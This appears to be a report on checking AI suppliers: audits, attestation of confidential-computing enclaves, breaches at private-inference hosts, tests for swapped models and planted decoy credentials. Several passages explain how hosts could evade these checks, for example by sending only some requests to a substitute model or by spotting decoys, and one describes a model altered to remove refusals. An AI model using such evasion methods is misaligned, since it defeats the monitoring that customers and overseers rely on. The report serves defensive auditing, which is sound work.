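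Auditors could keep the shared reports and check that they fit together. For every control that the developer expects of a supplier, the auditor would have to find the test in the supplier's report, then do the same for that supplier's own suppliers until every expected control had been checked. In the clinic's case, this would have exposed the untested deletion without any new inspections. It would mainly take reading time, and each supplier would have to agree to show its report to an auditor further up the chain. It would not prevent faked reports, though a reader who has to find the actual tests is more likely to notice when they are missing.

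Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to some audits than to others. A company that ranks job applicants has an interest in hiding how its program weighs them, and testing the combined system for bias may require outsiders to run it many times. Matching controls would only show an auditor who deletes what and who holds the keys, and auditors already work under confidentiality agreements. A supplier that refuses even this check is more likely protecting its customer list or price margins than an invention.

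Neither approach would catch everything. A Type 2 auditor samples records from a past period and would probably have missed the prompt thieves Moore exposed by testing live traffic with planted secrets. Audits are better at finding what a company never set up, such as a deletion routine, than at finding an intruder.

The AICPA is piloting a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and expects a full launch in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. If it allows companies to carve out the model provider and the host, the new certificate won't cover those suppliers' controls, just as the old ones don't.

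### Registers of who is responsible

Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach: an independent legal registry, open for anyone to consult, that ties each AI system and data asset to at least one identified person or company. Each entry would include machine-readable legal terms, and software would check an agent's actions against them in real time. Businesses would have good reason to deal only with registered agents, and governments could make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. Existing technical protocols can confirm that an agent had permission to connect to a system, but the registry would also show who is legally responsible for the agent.

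A registry would establish who is responsible for the clinic's notes tool and its model. It wouldn't show who received a particular transcript unless every company that handled the transcript recorded doing so. The proposal is untested, and its stated limits include participants who stay outside the framework. The individuals who resold access to models from home computers would have been unlikely to register.

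A full public register of who supplies whom would help customers work out which companies to worry about after a breach, but thieves could use it beforehand to find the small host that holds the keys of the most interesting customers. Competitors could also use it to see one another's purchasing decisions. DORA gives the register to the regulator and keeps it out of public view, which seems the better model for the deeper suppliers in an AI chain. The clinic's patients could still get the names that concern their own data, which European law already entitles them to ask for.

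## Can technical evidence replace trust in suppliers?

Audits cover a past period, but evidence from the machines can be more current. A server's chips can sign a statement identifying the software they are running, and the developer can check it before sending anything. The developer can also test a host from outside by comparing its answers with those of a genuine copy of the model, or by planting fake secrets in prompts, as Moore's team did.

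### How a server proves what it is running

Encryption protects a transcript on its way to the host, but a model can only work on readable text. While the model is running, anyone with administrator rights on the server can normally read the text too. Confidential computing runs software in a way that prevents even the server's owner from reading the data being processed. AI companies that use it often call their service "private inference".

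If the clinic's inference host offered it, a request would go like this:

1. The host starts its model server inside an enclave, an isolated environment whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The model also needs a graphics chip. According to Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter*, the NVIDIA chip checks its own firmware as it starts, and then it and the enclave verify each other and set up an encrypted channel.
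2. As the software loads, the processor calculates hashes of it, known as measurements. Changing a single measured setting produces a different result.
3. The processor signs a report of the measurements with a key that the chip maker has certified. This signed report is a remote attestation. It can also vouch for a public encryption key that belongs to the enclave.
4. The developer's software checks the signature and compares the measurements with values that somebody has calculated from the published source code. Phala's documentation warns that the service's own labels for its source code are "not a trust root", so the developer needs a list of approved values from an independent source.
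5. If everything matches, the developer's software encrypts the transcript with the enclave's public key. Only the enclave has the private key that can decrypt it.

Some systems add a second check before releasing keys. In dstack, open-source software for running enclaves, a key service runs in its own enclave and verifies an application's attestation before giving the application the keys to its stored data.

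The comparison in step 4 matters most, and it is easy to leave out. A developer that skips it gets the same note back.

WhatsApp uses confidential computing for AI features that work on private messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system and found that its attestation reports contained no timestamp and no random number from the user's phone (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and keys and passed off another server as that enclave indefinitely. A random number from the phone prevents this because an old report can't contain it. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, also made the app check how recently the server's firmware had been patched, using data signed by AMD that compromised firmware can't forge.

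Running a model in an enclave takes little extra computing power. Chrapek and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chip, and the loss shrank as requests got longer and the chip handled more at once. Newer chips may differ. Despite the small loss, Miller (2026) estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that hosts with enclaves carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles each day. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

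### Whom the clinic still has to trust

| Company | Could it still read the transcript? |
|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, since it makes the transcript and receives the note |
| Aggregator | Yes, unless the developer encrypts the text for the enclave and the reply is equally well protected |
| Inference host | Not with administrator rights alone, if the enclave has no back door |
| Cloud host | Not remotely, but someone with physical access to the machine might |
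| Chip makers | They vouch for the chips, so a leaked signing key or a design flaw would undermine every attestation |
| Authors of the software in the enclave | A mistake or back door in their code could expose the text |

Confidential computing therefore lets fewer companies read the transcript, but the clinic must also rely on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. The host and the cloud company would probably remain subprocessors in law, because their machines still process the data.

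Private inference still requires more trust in the cloud host than its sales material tends to suggest. In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device between the processor and its memory to read encrypted traffic and work out secret keys. The attack requires physical access, which Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* is exactly what enclaves are supposed to withstand. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a newer attack that works against Intel's and AMD's enclaves. The attacker needs control of the server and a similar device, which is used to feed the processor out-of-date encrypted data.

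It therefore matters who has the machine, which an attestation doesn't show. Phala (2025) conceded in its response to TEE.fail that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes attempts to fix this, including Proof of Cloud, in which witnesses vouch that a machine belongs to a particular cloud operator. Google Cloud's attestations included no real endorsement from Google for Intel's or AMD's enclaves. Until that changes, a clinic that needs its data to stay in the EU has to rely on the contract. It also gets much stronger protection from an enclave in a guarded data centre, whose owner it already had some reason to trust, than from one in a stranger's flat.

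Whether an aggregator can read the answers users receive depends on details of the encryption. Venice, a reseller of private inference, advertises end-to-end encryption, but the key for encrypting the answer travels in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. A researcher known as KTibow showed in November that an insider, or anyone who broke into Venice, could substitute their own key and read the answers. Miller reports that four volunteer reviews since March, including his own, had missed the flaw.

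Apple has the strongest incentive to get the code right, since it designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers behind Private Cloud Compute, its system for AI requests that an iPhone can't handle itself. But a researcher at the security company Sentry earned $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw there, which lets a crafted file name reach files outside the intended folder (Sentry, *Beyond Prompt Injection*, 2026). Apple's design also leaves customers relying on one company for nearly everything. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes a similar service that runs on hardware anyone can buy and gives customers proof they can verify independently of the operator.

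### What went wrong at Phala

Phala sells only private inference, so its customers were paying to keep their requests unreadable during processing. According to Cornelißen's summary of Phala's preliminary report, an attacker took over an inference server that Phala had put into production without its full hardening and could read requests as they were processed. The exposed requests came through OpenRouter for one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, between 21 October and the early hours of 8 November 2026, a little over 18 days.

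Miller, drawing on Phala's later and more detailed report, adds that the attack began at Phala's monitoring dashboard, outside the enclave's protection, and that the server was running in a developer bypass mode. He concludes that the enclave would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Miller knows the technology well but isn't a detached observer. The repository for dstack, which Phala and NEAR AI both build on, lists him as one of its original contributors.

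Phala did offer attestation for the affected model. On its model page, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), it listed an attestation report and signed receipts and told customers to verify them with suitable software. It is unclear whether anyone did. On an advertising page, *Private Inference*, Phala said that OpenRouter sent its enterprise tier through Phala, and described the receipt as "the audit trail". But a developer who uses an aggregator sends requests to the aggregator, which would have to check the attestation itself or pass the evidence on to the developer.

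A strict check of the breached server should have failed for all 18 days. Perhaps nobody ran one, or the check accepted the developer mode, or it covered only the gateway that receives requests and not the server behind it.

One earlier warning came from *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that automatically re-verifies hosts' attestations every day. On 5 May it recorded that every Phala model it covered on the RedPill service started from a development version of the operating system, which let the operator log in from outside and so defeated the purpose of an enclave. Phala hadn't hidden the setting, which was visible in the attestation. The chip had correctly signed a report of an insecure set-up, but only a reader who knew what to look for would have recognised the problem. We don't know whether the same weakness played a part in October.

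Software that checks the evidence can also be too lenient. According to the registry, Phala's own verifier read the certificates from NVIDIA and Intel without verifying their signatures, and the registry's checks inherited this fault.

Phala had another incident in between, on 1 June, when an attacker found that some of its cloud service's controls let users change protected machines they didn't own. According to Phala's post-mortem (2026), the attacker replaced the start-up scripts on other customers' machines with one that copied out their secrets, and saving the change restarted the machines. The chip's measurements on these systems include the start-up script, so a customer who compared measurements afterwards should have seen a difference, but the secrets had already been copied.

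### When the enclave works and the software doesn't

NEAR AI, a competitor of Phala's, had its enclaves switched on, but an attacker still got in between 6 and 8 November through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that the attacker could have observed requests being processed on one server on 8 November, including confidential ones. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents on an older system without enclaves.

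SGLang has a control for updating a model's weights that can execute code contained in the data it receives, so operators are supposed to protect it with an administrator password. According to Miller, NEAR AI's configuration never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let outside requests reach the control. An attestation would have been valid throughout, because the server was running exactly the software NEAR AI had published.

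Because the software was public, the app maker teemoon could review every NEAR AI release from July onward, and it came close to finding the vulnerability. It noticed in August that the controls had no password and in September that only the proxy protected them. It missed the flaw in the proxy and didn't notice that one of the controls could run code. Miller says the only professional audit of this family of software was one of dstack in 2025, and knows of no private inference host that rewards people for reporting flaws in it. That audit compared the development and production versions of the operating system, but a code audit can't establish which version a host will start later.

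An attestation shows the clinic that a particular program is running, but someone competent still has to read that program, and again after every update.

### Is the host running the model it sells?

In November, Prime Intellect, another inference host, discovered that an intruder had replaced one of its deployments of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a copy altered to remove refusals. The copy answered customers for about 53 hours. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) reports that the copy did as well as the original on two tests of ability, but refused only 1 of 100 harmful requests, compared with 98 for the original. Prime Intellect found no sign that the intruder had recorded any prompts.

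A customer can look for swaps like this from outside by comparing the host's answers with those of a genuine copy. Model outputs are partly random, so even two genuine copies won't give identical answers, and the customer has to test whether the answers differ more than chance would explain.

Suppose the developer asks a genuine copy and the host's copy to "name a colour", four times each. The genuine copy answers blue, blue, blue, red. The host's copy answers blue, red, red, red. Count a pair of answers as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't:

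- Among the genuine copy's answers, 3 of the 6 possible pairs match, an average of 0.5. The same is true of the host's.
- Between the two groups, 6 of the 16 pairs match, an average of 0.375.
- The discrepancy is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

If all eight answers are pooled and split at random into two groups of four, 34 of the 70 possible splits give a discrepancy of at least 0.25. Two identical models would therefore produce a discrepancy this large about half the time, so the developer has learned almost nothing. With 40 answers from each copy in the same proportions (30 blue and 10 red against 10 blue and 30 red), the chance falls to about 1 in 67,000.

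Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied this idea to many prompts at once in *Model Equality Testing*, using a score for how similar two passages of text are. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the kinds of alteration they tried. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Even if the test wrongly flagged one in 20 unaltered endpoints, that would explain only one or two of the 11.

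A failed test doesn't show why the answers differ. The host might have substituted a cheaper model, or compressed the right one to save memory, which its terms may allow. The developer also needs a genuine copy for comparison. It can run an open-weight model on a rented machine, but for a closed model it can only use the maker's own service.

A dishonest host could make the test much harder by sending only some requests to the substitute. In the colour example, if the host sent one request in ten to the substitute, blue would fall from 75% of answers to 70%. The developer would then need about 1,250 answers from each copy to have a four-in-five chance of noticing the difference. The host might also notice someone asking for a colour 1,250 times. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of detecting substitution and finds that methods based only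 on the text are weak against subtle or adaptive cheating. Methods that use the probabilities the model gave each word work better, but many services don't provide those probabilities.

Unofficial resellers of closed models seem to be the least reliable suppliers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers and examined three of them closely. Models failed about 46% of the tests meant to confirm their identity. Three services are too few to estimate a failure rate for all such resellers, but some published research probably describes models that the researchers never used.

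The choice of questions matters more than their number. At Prime Intellect, a long science test would have missed the swap, but three harmful requests would almost certainly have exposed it, provided they reached the altered deployment. A clinic would care more about whether the model invents doses, so its developer could keep a set of difficult fictional consultations and send them to the host every day.

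Attestation can help here too, if the measured software checks the hash of the weights before loading them. Even comparing model names can be useful. *Is private inference real yet?* reports that on 5 May, a client that compared the requested model name with the one in use caught a private inference host serving one of Alibaba's Qwen models to people who had asked for DeepSeek V3.1.

### Planted credentials as a standing audit

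Statistical tests can't show who else read the prompt. Planted credentials can, and OpenRouter now wants to run them continuously.

How well decoys work depends on how many a customer sends and when. Suppose a thief copies one request in 100 and tries half of the passwords found in them. Each decoy has a 0.5% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance that *n* decoys set off at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*, which is 39% for 100 decoys and more than 99% for 1,000. But the thefts in the largest breach, in October, came in short bursts, which 1,000 decoys sent on one afternoon could all have missed, so it is better to send a few every hour.

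Planting passwords in prompts works best against people who steal prompts to profit from the passwords, because they have to try them. According to The Hacker News, the October thief's attempts to use the planted Amazon keys produced tens of thousands of requests to Amazon, and on 1 November the thief brought in an AI-driven hacking tool only to check which keys still worked. A blackmailer who wants medical records or a company that wants training data has no reason to try the passwords.

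A supplier could easily spot a careless set of decoys. An Amazon access key encodes the number of the account it belongs to, so a thief can compare it with a list of testers' accounts without using the key. A hundred prompts from a new customer, each containing a password, would also look odd. Hosts may also take the sensible precaution of stripping out anything that resembles a password before they store a prompt, which would remove the decoy but leave the rest of the conversation on disk.

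An aggregator is well placed to test a host covertly because it can mix decoys into thousands of real customers' requests from the same account. A host that wanted to behave well only under test couldn't tell which requests were tests. But the aggregator shouldn't be the only tester, because it may itself be forwarding traffic to companies it hasn't disclosed. The developer should also plant its own decoys, using invented consultations and never a real patient's.

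Because of Moore's experiment, a company that breaks its promise not to store prompts now knows not to open the links. If links go unopened in future tests, that will be weaker evidence that a supplier is keeping its promise than it would have been in July.

### Which duties a machine can check

| Duty in the clinic's contract | Technical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved software | Attestation, compared with an independent list | Flaws in the approved software |
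| Supply the agreed model | A hash of the weights inside the enclave, or statistical tests | Occasional swaps, if the developer has only the tests |
| Keep data in the EU | Little so far; Proof of Cloud may help | Most of it |
| Store nothing after answering | Attested code that has no way of writing or sending out the text | Copies outside the enclave |
| Let nobody else read prompts | Planted credentials | Readers who never use what they find |
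| Use the data only for the note | None directly | Everything outside the enclave |
| Never train on the data | None directly | Any copy that exists in readable form |
| Test the model's safety properly | A signed record that a particular test ran on particular weights | Whether it was the right test |

Inside an enclave, engineering can partly enforce the promises about purpose and training. If the approved code lets a transcript leave only as a note, the host can't train on it later. A contract can't guarantee this. The protection holds however many companies stand between the clinic and the host, as long as each of them passes along only encrypted text.

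But the developer may keep readable copies of its own, as Accurx does for 30 days. Chips at the inference host can't show what the developer does with those copies, and a finished model doesn't include a reliable record of the texts it was trained on. To learn that the developer had broken its promise, the clinic would need audits and someone inside the company willing to talk.

Safety testing depends most on human judgement. A chip could sign a statement that a model scored 97% on a set of medical questions, which would stop a provider from inventing the score or testing a different model. The signature couldn't show that the questions resembled a ten-minute consultation with a patient who mumbles. Irregular's flawed scenario, in which the model was attacking a real company's website, would have produced equally valid signatures.
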